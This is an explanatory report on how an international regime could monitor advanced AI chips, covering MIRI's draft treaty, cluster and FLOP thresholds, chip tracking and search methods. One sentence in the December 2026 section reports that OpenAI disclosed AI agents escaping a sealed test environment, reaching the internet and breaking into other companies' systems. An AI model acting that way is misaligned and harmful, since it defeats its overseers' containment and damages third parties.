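# Monitoring advanced AI chips: how a regime could work and how long it could last

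## Why AI chips are the thing to monitor

Monitoring AI chips means tracking who owns the specialised processors that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where those processors are and, in the more ambitious proposals, what they compute. Researchers, AI companies and some governments favour it for different purposes, from enforcing an export ban to stopping AI development worldwide. As of December 2026, there is no international monitoring regime, meaning a set of rules and institutions that tracks these chips across borders, limits how many anyone may hold unmonitored and checks what the rest are used for. The fullest design for one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.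 The paper includes the text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead, and uses "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

### What the chips do, and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers. On AI work, AI chips typically outperform an ordinary computer's processor by a factor of tens to thousands. Nvidia's H100 was one of the most common in mid-2025. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts its price at around $30,000. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, somewhat less than a microwave oven, but it may run day and night for years. It is meant for data centres with industrial power and cooling,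 and hardly anyone would want one at home.

Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers as it goes. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a leading model uses a vast number of chips for months, while running a copy of it takes far fewer. The same chip can do either job, so counting chips is not enough to tell which they are doing.

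The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 manages at most about 10<sup>15</sup> of them per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend a good part of their time waiting for data from one another; half is a reasonable if slightly generous assumption. The length of a run is then:

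time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × fraction of peak speed)

The Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry in January 2025 with its model R1. Scher and colleagues put R1's total training compute at roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A thousand H100s running at half speed would take about three months to do that much computation, and sixteen would take almost sixteen years. MIRI's draft would require monitoring for any group of more than sixteen chips. Counting chips is appealing mostly because a limit on how many chips someone can gather in secret also limits how fast they can train a large model.

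Chips differ in speed, so any rule needs a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia's later B200 is equal to a little over two H100s. The exact conversion depends on the number format used in the measurement, which leaves some room for dispute in borderline cases.

### Four properties of computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the standard case for monitoring chips rather than the other inputs to AI. It argues that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated.

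Larger clusters of AI chips are easier to detect. A hundred thousand H100s cost about $3 billion and draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site like that needs heavy transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* considers whether a data centre could be hidden inside a mountain. The diesel generators at the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker in Colorado, could probably power around 10,000 of the most advanced chips, burning about one tank truck of fuel a day. Powering 200,000 chips would take twenty trucks a day, enough traffic to be noticed.

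This is persuasive for very large sites but much less so for small ones, because thirty H100s draw only about 21 kilowatts, less than many restaurant kitchens. The supplement says its optimism depends on a cutting-edge model continuing to need more than 100,000 chips.

Chips are excludable, meaning that people can be kept from using them, because they are physical objects. A manufacturer can refuse to sell a chip, and a customs officer can stop it at a port. These controls are incomplete, because smugglers move chips across borders and a customer in a country that cannot buy them may still rent time on them over the internet.

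AI chips are quantifiable, meaning that an inspector can count them, look up their speed and calculate the most training they could have done in a given period. There is no comparable unit for the quality of a dataset or an algorithm. But the amount of computation doesn't show how dangerous the resulting system is. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous system, so they propose low limits.

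Only a few firms can fabricate advanced AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. A regime could therefore track new chips from the factory onward by supervising a small number of firms, but it would also have to find the chips that left the factory before tracking began.

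Data and algorithms have none of these properties to a useful degree. Both are information, and copying information costs almost nothing. A government cannot recall a published method or detect a new one by satellite. Restricting algorithms means restricting what researchers do and publish, and it is unclear how many people that involves. According to the supplement, the people with the right skills probably number in the hundreds or low thousands, but a cautious estimate could be far higher because the world has tens of millions of software engineers.

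Chips are the easiest ingredient of advanced AI to monitor, but monitoring them is not enough. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same hardware, so a fixed number of chips can do more each year. Scher and colleagues accept this and pair the chip limits in their draft with legal bans on certain research, because they think both are needed. Inspectors would check compliance with the bans partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

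### Three purposes

The least ambitious use of monitoring is to enforce one country's export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly. In this case, a single government does the monitoring, without needing China's consent, and mostly wants to know whether a chip is still with the buyer it approved.

This purpose has the most powerful backers. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* quotes the Trump administration's 2025 plan, which calls denying adversaries advanced computing power "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, strongly agreed, but criticized the administration for having just reversed itself on exports to China of the H20, another Nvidia chip. Chhabra (2025), who spoke for Anthropic at a Senate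 hearing that December, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, wants the government to require location verification for advanced AI chips, and several bills in Congress have aimed at chip tracking.

Firms that sell chips or computing services see it differently. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, from March 2025, says Anthropic's support for stronger controls puts it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia. Outside the industry, the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also criticizes the American controls, which it traces partly to the idea of "compute governance", and faults Washington for picturing a contest that only one side can win. The Chinese government, the target of the controls, has objected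 to them from the start.

Monitoring can also verify limits that rivals have agreed on, but this requires much more of them. Each side has to let the other, or an inspector both accept, see enough of its data centres to be convinced, without giving away commercial or military secrets. Monitoring must establish what the chips are used for as well as where they are, because both sides will be running large numbers of them legally. Supporters include the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

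*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents a plan to slow AI down. The last and possibly hardest part is coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which also lobbies for export controls. The two positions are compatible in principle but work against each other in practice, because export controls keep chips away from China, while coordination requires China to let inspectors in to count its chips.

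The most ambitious purpose is to halt progress toward superintelligence, which is what MIRI wants. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to reach every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They acknowledge that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections and opening some paths to authoritarian abuse. They also say that there is no political will for it.

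Amodei explicitly rejects a halt. He uses "pacing" to mean that training and technical progress continue, but companies get time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. MIRI's researchers think the wait could be decades, which would require a much tougher regime than a wait of two years.

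### Where things stand in December 2026

AI companies themselves began talking about slowing down in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism on June 4. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies.

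A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures a day after publication (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

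The petition's request is narrower than some coverage suggested. The signatories ask for the means to slow down, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They do not mention chips, and chip monitoring is only one candidate for those means. Sutskever added in a personal comment, "This works only if it is done internationally". The petition gained support in Congress within a week, when Gottheimer (2026) endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

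Amodei followed in September with his three-step plan. The first step, which Anthropic immediately committed to, places outside evaluators inside each company with the same access as an employee, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. The third is coordination with China and other authoritarian states. Evaluators offer a way to verify promises without monitoring chips, but they have to be let in, which seems less likely at a secret government project than at a San Francisco company.

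The American and Chinese governments were talking during the same months, and Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. It was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the same substance in the seventh of its eight items, but uses a different name for the technology. The White House announced that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua continued to use "AI". The dialogue's American title is therefore not evidence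 that the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

Xinhua's list includes nothing about counting chips, limiting training or admitting inspectors. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer the next day that they had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They were far apart on regulation, with Trump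 warning that rules could hamper innovation and Xi calling for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that Trump and Xi left unresolved at their Shenzhen meeting. Washington had tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China just before they met.

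## Which chips would be covered, and how many anyone could hold

Before the United States and China could agree on limits for AI chips, they would have to settle which chips to count. MIRI's draft treaty mostly regulates groups of chips, called "covered chip clusters", rather than single chips. A covered cluster is a set of AI chips with more combined computing speed than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task over a network of any speed. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so an ordinary connection alone does not make neighbours' computers count as one set.

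Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which puts the limit at 15,840 trillion. To compare number formats, they multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the product is the same for both.

The unit is still rough because, as *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out, one operation does more work on some chips than on others. Converting speeds between common chips is simple enough, though. The table below uses chip speeds from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper by a MIRI researcher.

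| Set of chips | H100-equivalents | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips | 15.8 | No |
| Two servers with eight H100s each, in one building | 16 | No |
| One server with eight B200s | about 18 | Yes |
| Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building | 24 | Yes |
| 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, linked | about 30 | Yes |
| Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips | about 164 | Yes |
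| Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 | about 233 | Yes |

Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, and their owner could keep them without telling anyone because the rule begins at "greater than 16". The limit is set as a computing speed, so it allows fewer chips as chips get faster. It allows only seven of the next-generation B200s, so a single eight-chip B200 server is over the limit.

Rahman thinks the first row of the table is a loophole. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's speed, but the larger version has as much memory and costs around $7,000. Fifty of them stay under the limit and have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of about 240 billion parameters. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for 91 billion. Rahman would therefore cover any cluster that exceeds sixteen H100s in either speed or memory. An ordinary eight-chip server, with 640 gigabytes, would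 remain exempt.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, propose a global "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They prefer a simple main trigger and consider measures of memory speed and connection speed too complex and variable for anything but secondary checks. This is a fair point about memory speed, but Rahman's test uses memory size, which anyone can read off a specification sheet.

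### Where the number 16 comes from

The cluster limit is meant to reinforce limits on training. MIRI's draft forbids training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need advance approval and may be monitored, while smaller runs need no permission. Switching to 8-bit numbers does not help a developer stay under a threshold, because an 8-bit operation counts as a full one.

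A lower ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. A treaty cannot take back the downloaded copies, but Scher and colleagues think it can still prevent people from changing them much.

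These numbers are very low by the standards of existing law, for which Rahman lists the main examples. The European Union requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and California has had transparency rules for developers above 10<sup>26</sup> since 2025. Until January 2025, an American executive order required companies to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup>. All of these rules let the training go ahead, while MIRI would ban a run that costs around a million dollars.

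MIRI defends the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP threshold in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can know what a system can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late. Developers can estimate FLOP before training starts. Since nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff, where the right decision is to brake. It admits that 10<sup>24</sup> is also a gamble, because it assumes that the algorithms and data available when the treaty starts are not good enough to produce superintelligence with that much computation.

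The formula for the length of a training run connects these thresholds to the 16-chip limit. In the 8-bit format an H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At half that speed, sixteen of them manage

16 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second.

The sixteen chips would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in a hundred times as long, about two years. So someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could break the approval rule in just over a week, but would need two years to break the ban. Both times double in the 16-bit format. MIRI says a two-year run would be longer than any before it and might be detected.

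A two-year training time may be less of an obstacle under a treaty than it would be today. Rahman calculates that, at today's rate of progress, no training run should last longer than about four and a half months, because a developer who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish with a better model. A treaty that slowed growth in all three would make longer runs worthwhile. Under the growth rates that Rahman assumes for MIRI's treaty, the longest sensible run is 740 days, slightly longer than sixteen H100s would need.

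The ceiling for older models is weaker still. A small group with 16 legal, unmonitored chips could reach the limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 73 days and then exceed it. The cluster limit protects much better against training a large new model than against modifying one that is already on the internet.

### Hard cases

Three eight-chip servers in one building are a covered cluster even if no cable connects them. Scher and colleagues give this example but don't define how close together chips must be to count as in the same place. Two companies renting different floors of an office block might together exceed the limit without knowing about each other. A final treaty would need a rule for this, perhaps one based on who controls the chips.

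Suppose that twenty people each keep eight H100s at home. Their 160 chips would count as one covered cluster if they trained a model together over the internet, however slow the connection, but not if they worked separately. An inspector outside their homes could not tell which they were doing, because only the software differs. The draft also forbids splitting up a cluster or rotating chips between sites to escape the rules, but enforcing this ban is much harder than writing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a training run among several cloud providers to the way money launderers break up transactions to stay under reporting limits.

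The draft treaty could cover even a university's large, public and harmless weather cluster, because the list of covered clusters includes "every supercomputer". If the cluster had more than sixteen H100-equivalents of AI chips, the university would have to declare it and admit inspectors. It could still simulate the weather, since the training thresholds apply only to AI models. Training an AI forecasting model with more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would require approval, though the treaty's technical body could grant an exemption, as it could for medical technology or self-driving cars.

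The university might have more trouble with the rule on where chips are kept. Under the draft, countries should avoid putting AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers, because mixed sites are harder to check. But mixed sites are common, and Scher and colleagues concede that the rule isn't strictly necessary and may cost more than it saves.

It is less clear whether the rules cover a supercomputer made only of ordinary processors. The definition refers to AI chips, but the commentary says the rules cover any chips that could be configured for AI if their total speed is over the limit. On the commentary's reading, the weather cluster is covered whatever chips it contains.

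### Owning chips and using them

The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft applies only to chips outside monitored facilities. A company could own a million H100s, provided that they were in declared facilities and inspectors could check how they were used. Large data centres would stay where they are, under the same owners, and could continue permitted work such as running existing models.

Smaller holders might have to give up possession of their chips. Someone with forty H100s in an office might have to send them to a larger, monitored data centre, but would keep legal title and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this is too much to ask, since cloud customers already work this way, though those customers chose the arrangement. The owner would also take on a new risk, because chips are gathered in declared sites partly to make them easier to disable if a country breaks the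 treaty. The draft doesn't require governments to take ownership of chips, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could do so through eminent domain and pay compensation.

The limits on use apply to everyone, including people with unmonitored chips. The owner of eight H100s would not have to declare them, but would still need approval for a training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a threshold the chips could reach in about fifteen days. In practice, compliance would depend on the owner's honesty. MIRI accepts that because eight chips would take four years to reach the level at which training is forbidden.

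MIRI's draft treaty also places fairly light controls on loose chips. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to detect new clusters forming, but they would not have to register every chip. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to be left once all the clusters are in the inventory. The Pause Button proposal, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, goes further. It would give every high-performance chip an identifier at the factory and record each change of owner in a register. It would also cap how many chips the world produces and how many each buyer may purchase, with the production caps modeled on the American system of annual quotas for controlled drugs.

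### Eight, sixteen or sixty-four

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests a stricter limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the book's website, defends this limit. It concedes that "something would be lost", but argues that few people would be affected, since nine H100s cost at least $270,000. It also argues that a limit that is too low would hamper some interesting projects, whereas one that is too high could lead to everyone's death, and that there is no point in trying to find the exact level at which a data centre becomes risky. The figure of eight was only an example, and the draft treaty on the same website sets the limit at sixteen.

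One critic argued online that a limit of sixteen chips is far too strict. By the critic's figures, the largest training runs took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s would need 1,981 years to do that much 16-bit computation, much longer than any ban would last. Assuming that algorithms become ten times more efficient and that a fifty-year delay is enough, the critic arrived at a limit of 64 chips.

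MIRI replied that the two sides were using different limits. The critic wanted to prevent training runs as large as those for today's largest models, while MIRI wants to prevent any above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a limit 500 times smaller. MIRI also thought the calculation should use the 8-bit format, which cuts the critic's fifty years to twenty-five. The table shows how long each number of H100s would take at 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, with no improvement in algorithms.

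| Unmonitored H100s | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 4 years | 40 years | 2,000 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years | 1,000 years |
| 64 | 2 days | 6 months | 5 years | 250 years |

The argument about the number of chips is mostly about how much training is dangerous, and nobody can settle that yet. A limit of 64 chips is clearly too high if the right ceiling is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because anyone could break the ban in six months with hardware that no inspector visits. But even 64 is cautious if the ceiling belongs near today's largest models. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a possible initial ceiling, which would allow 160 unmonitored chips with MIRI's two-year margin.

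The critic's weakest assumption is the tenfold gain in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes roughly two years, so fifty years of safety would require a research ban that works almost perfectly. The same problem applies to MIRI's own limit, which Scher and colleagues say may have to fall to eight.

A lower limit would be harder to enforce, and MIRI doubts that anyone could reliably monitor even a limit of sixteen chips. By comparison, the American executive order required reports only on clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

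The treaty's initial limit could change quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto.

### Gaming cards and home computers

For now, none of these limits would affect an ordinary household. A standard American wall outlet supplies at most about 1,800 watts, enough for two H100s. Sixteen would draw more than 11 kilowatts.

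In July 2026, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defended Plan A, a proposed deal in which the United States and China would both know where all the AI chips are. He told critics that Plan A would regulate AI chips and leave phones and laptops alone. One reader replied that phones and laptops had never been the concern. The reader had built a desktop computer from old server parts in 2016, because they were cheaper than new hardware of the same power, and expected today's high-end chips to end up in homes the same way. The reader could accept rules only for hardware too powerful to run from a normal outlet, and only if the threshold rose as technology improved.

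MIRI's limit passes the first test today but fails the second, because an H100-equivalent is a fixed measure of speed. If home computers keep improving, some will eventually exceed the limit of sixteen H100-equivalents.

The line between AI chips and consumer chips is also hard to draw. The draft's definition includes graphics processors, which every gaming computer has, and any other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Nvidia sells desktop cards for AI work that are often within a factor of three of its data-centre chips. A contributor to the book's online supplement expects the treaty to cover these, and thinks the best gaming cards are probably more than a tenth as fast as an H100. At a third of an H100's speed, a site would need 49 cards to exceed the limit, and at a tenth it would need 161. No gamer has that many, but a large animation studio or a former cryptocurrency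 mine might, and would have to declare them unless the technical body exempted gaming cards.

Exempting every chip no faster than a consumer gaming card would be risky. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that consumer cards could replace data-centre chips, and that China's own AI chips are likely to be about as fast as high-end consumer cards. The exemption could therefore cover many of the Chinese chips that an agreement with China is supposed to count.

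Alexander's readers argued about whether regulators could distinguish AI chips from other chips by design instead of speed. Some said that AI chips are visibly built to multiply much larger grids of numbers, and that training on anything else costs about ten times as much. One of them said an arbitrary line would do, noting that American food regulators object to four rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not to three. Another reader replied that nobody makes money by adding hair to apple butter, whereas chipmakers would immediately design the fastest chip that stayed just under the line. The reply is the better argument, because regulators would have to keep moving the line, and each move would bring it closer to ordinary computers.

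Plan A, as one reader quotes it, has a fallback if production of consumer hardware is on track to roughly double. Governments might then cap the total and let buyers trade permits, redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or both. Several readers found the redesign more alarming than the cap. Graphics and AI training both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, so a chip that allowed graphics but blocked training might have to monitor what its owner was doing.

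Scher and colleagues rule out monitoring home computers, which they doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. They want to restrict research on algorithms partly so that home computers never become powerful enough to need monitoring.

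## Tracking where chips are

A limit of sixteen unmonitored chips only works if inspectors know where almost all the other chips are. They would have three separate jobs: following new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, finding chips that companies bought before tracking began, and checking that declared chips stay where they are. New chips are the easiest to track, because so few factories make them. Finding the old ones is the hardest job, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect it to be the first to become impossible as dangerous training needs fewer chips. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes.)

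### New chips

TSMC uses ASML's lithography machines to print an AI chip's logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. It has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the die and supplies it with data. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the die to the memory. Once the chips have been tested, server builders such as Dell and Lenovo put them into machines.

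Under MIRI's draft, the treaty's technical body would coordinate monitoring of all these steps, and of every sale and transfer, until the chip was installed in a declared data centre. Monitoring several steps would let inspectors compare totals. If memory makers had shipped enough for a million chips and packaging plants reported 900,000, memory for 100,000 chips would be unaccounted for. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Phone chips from the same plants could ship as they do now, because AI chips are easy to recognize by their large high-bandwidth memory and circuits for multiplying grids of numbers.

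The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles offers some precedent for tracking chips. It let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes x-ray it. A box of chips is much smaller than a missile, and Scher and colleagues concede that chips are also harder to monitor because nobody can tell from the outside what a chip does.

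The draft treaty presumes approval for chip sales between member countries and refusal for sales to anyone else. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, need the consensus of the treaty's governing council. The machine rule is stricter because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer, and a country might join the treaty, build a chip industry and then leave. The council could also cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

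Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking would still work even if the limit fell well below sixteen chips, because each chip has its own record. Theft in transit would be a bigger concern, since a thief would need fewer chips. A secret factory would also become more realistic if less advanced chips were enough for dangerous training, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the small clusters it supplied. If tracking failed altogether, governments could halt production at the handful of plants that make the chips. Scher and colleagues mention the same fallback, which would mean giving up the useful work those chips could have done.

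The technical case for this is convincing, with China's growing chip industry as the main exception. The politics are harder, and *How to Catch a GPU* considers only technical feasibility, leaving open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Registers, transfers and broken chips

Each government would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to give the technical body a register of its covered clusters. The register would list where the chips are, their type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days.

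Moving chips would require at least 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, even within one country. Inspectors could watch the move. In an emergency, a government could move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable. The technical body would then verify the report.

Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, and nobody could sell the parts without permission. These rules matter because large data centres discard a lot of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would discard 450 a year. A repair shop that revived a tenth of them would have 45, almost three times the limit for an unmonitored cluster.

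Nothing like this register exists today. American exporters file the details of each shipment, but those filings show only what a customer has received, not what it still has. Chips also get harder to trace with each sale. Some customers buy from Nvidia or a server builder, while others buy from one of many small resellers, who get their stock from a few large distributors. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does with the chips only if they know it intends to divert them, though the law does not let them ignore warning signs.

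Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. They rate this method's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. They also want the US government to create a central register of chip owners, though they doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate.

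### Finding chips that companies already own

Millions of AI chips were in use before anyone proposed to register them. Koopmanschap and Barten start with data from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

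A regime can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only 15 percent of the chips. A government can close much of this gap by ordering known owners to report where their chips are, but this won't reveal chips held by unknown owners or chips the government itself is hiding.

MIRI's researchers list eleven ways to search for AI chips. Governments would require owners to report their clusters, then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server builders. Even a classified project probably bought its chips through a channel that left records. Officials would interview people who build and maintain data centres, including cooling technicians. They would also check satellite images and electricity data for sites that use suspicious amounts of power. Inspectors would visit suspected sites, because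 a data centre is unmistakable from the inside.

Other methods suit small holdings better. A government could pay owners to hand in their chips, or offer them cheap electricity in a monitored facility. Undercover officers could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. The treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.

Scher and colleagues rate how well each method would work for a government searching its own territory. The ratings and deadlines are their own estimates, and nobody has tested them in a real search. "Strong" means very useful, and "partial" means somewhat useful but not reliable.

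| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to train to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days | 117 days | 2 years |
| Deadline for registration | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |
| Mandatory reporting | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Sales and supply records | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
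| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Interviews and informants | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong | Strong | Partial | – | – |
| Electricity use | Partial | Partial | – | – | – |
| Payment for handing in chips | – | – | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Undercover stings | – | – | – | Strong | Strong |
| Black-market monitoring | – | – | Partial | Strong | Strong |
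| Tracking through chip software | – | – | – | Partial | Partial |
| Whistleblowers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The deadlines roughly match how long the chips would take to reach the level at which MIRI would ban training. A hundred chips would need 117 days, and the government has 100 days to register them. The very largest sites are an exception because they could reach that level in hours. On day 1, officials would therefore go to the big data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, and aircraft would watch for suspicious activity. Over the following months, most clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips would move to larger monitored sites. The last stage, searching for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, takes up to two years.

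That timetable conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility. Honest owners could report their clusters within 120 days, but Scher and colleagues evidently don't expect governments to find all the others by then. They expect governments to register most of the world's chips very quickly, because a few large sites hold most of them.

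A second set of ratings covers checks on other countries. Sales records and whistleblowers are now rated strong at every size, and electricity data is now rated strong for the two largest sizes. Interviews drop to partial, and stings are excluded because undercover operations abroad would violate another country's sovereignty. The ratings for satellites and inspections stay the same.

The strong ratings for small clusters may be too high. Mandatory reporting finds only the clusters that owners report, and payments bring in chips only from people willing to sell. A government would depend on informants, stings and luck to find a hundred chips that someone was determined to hide.

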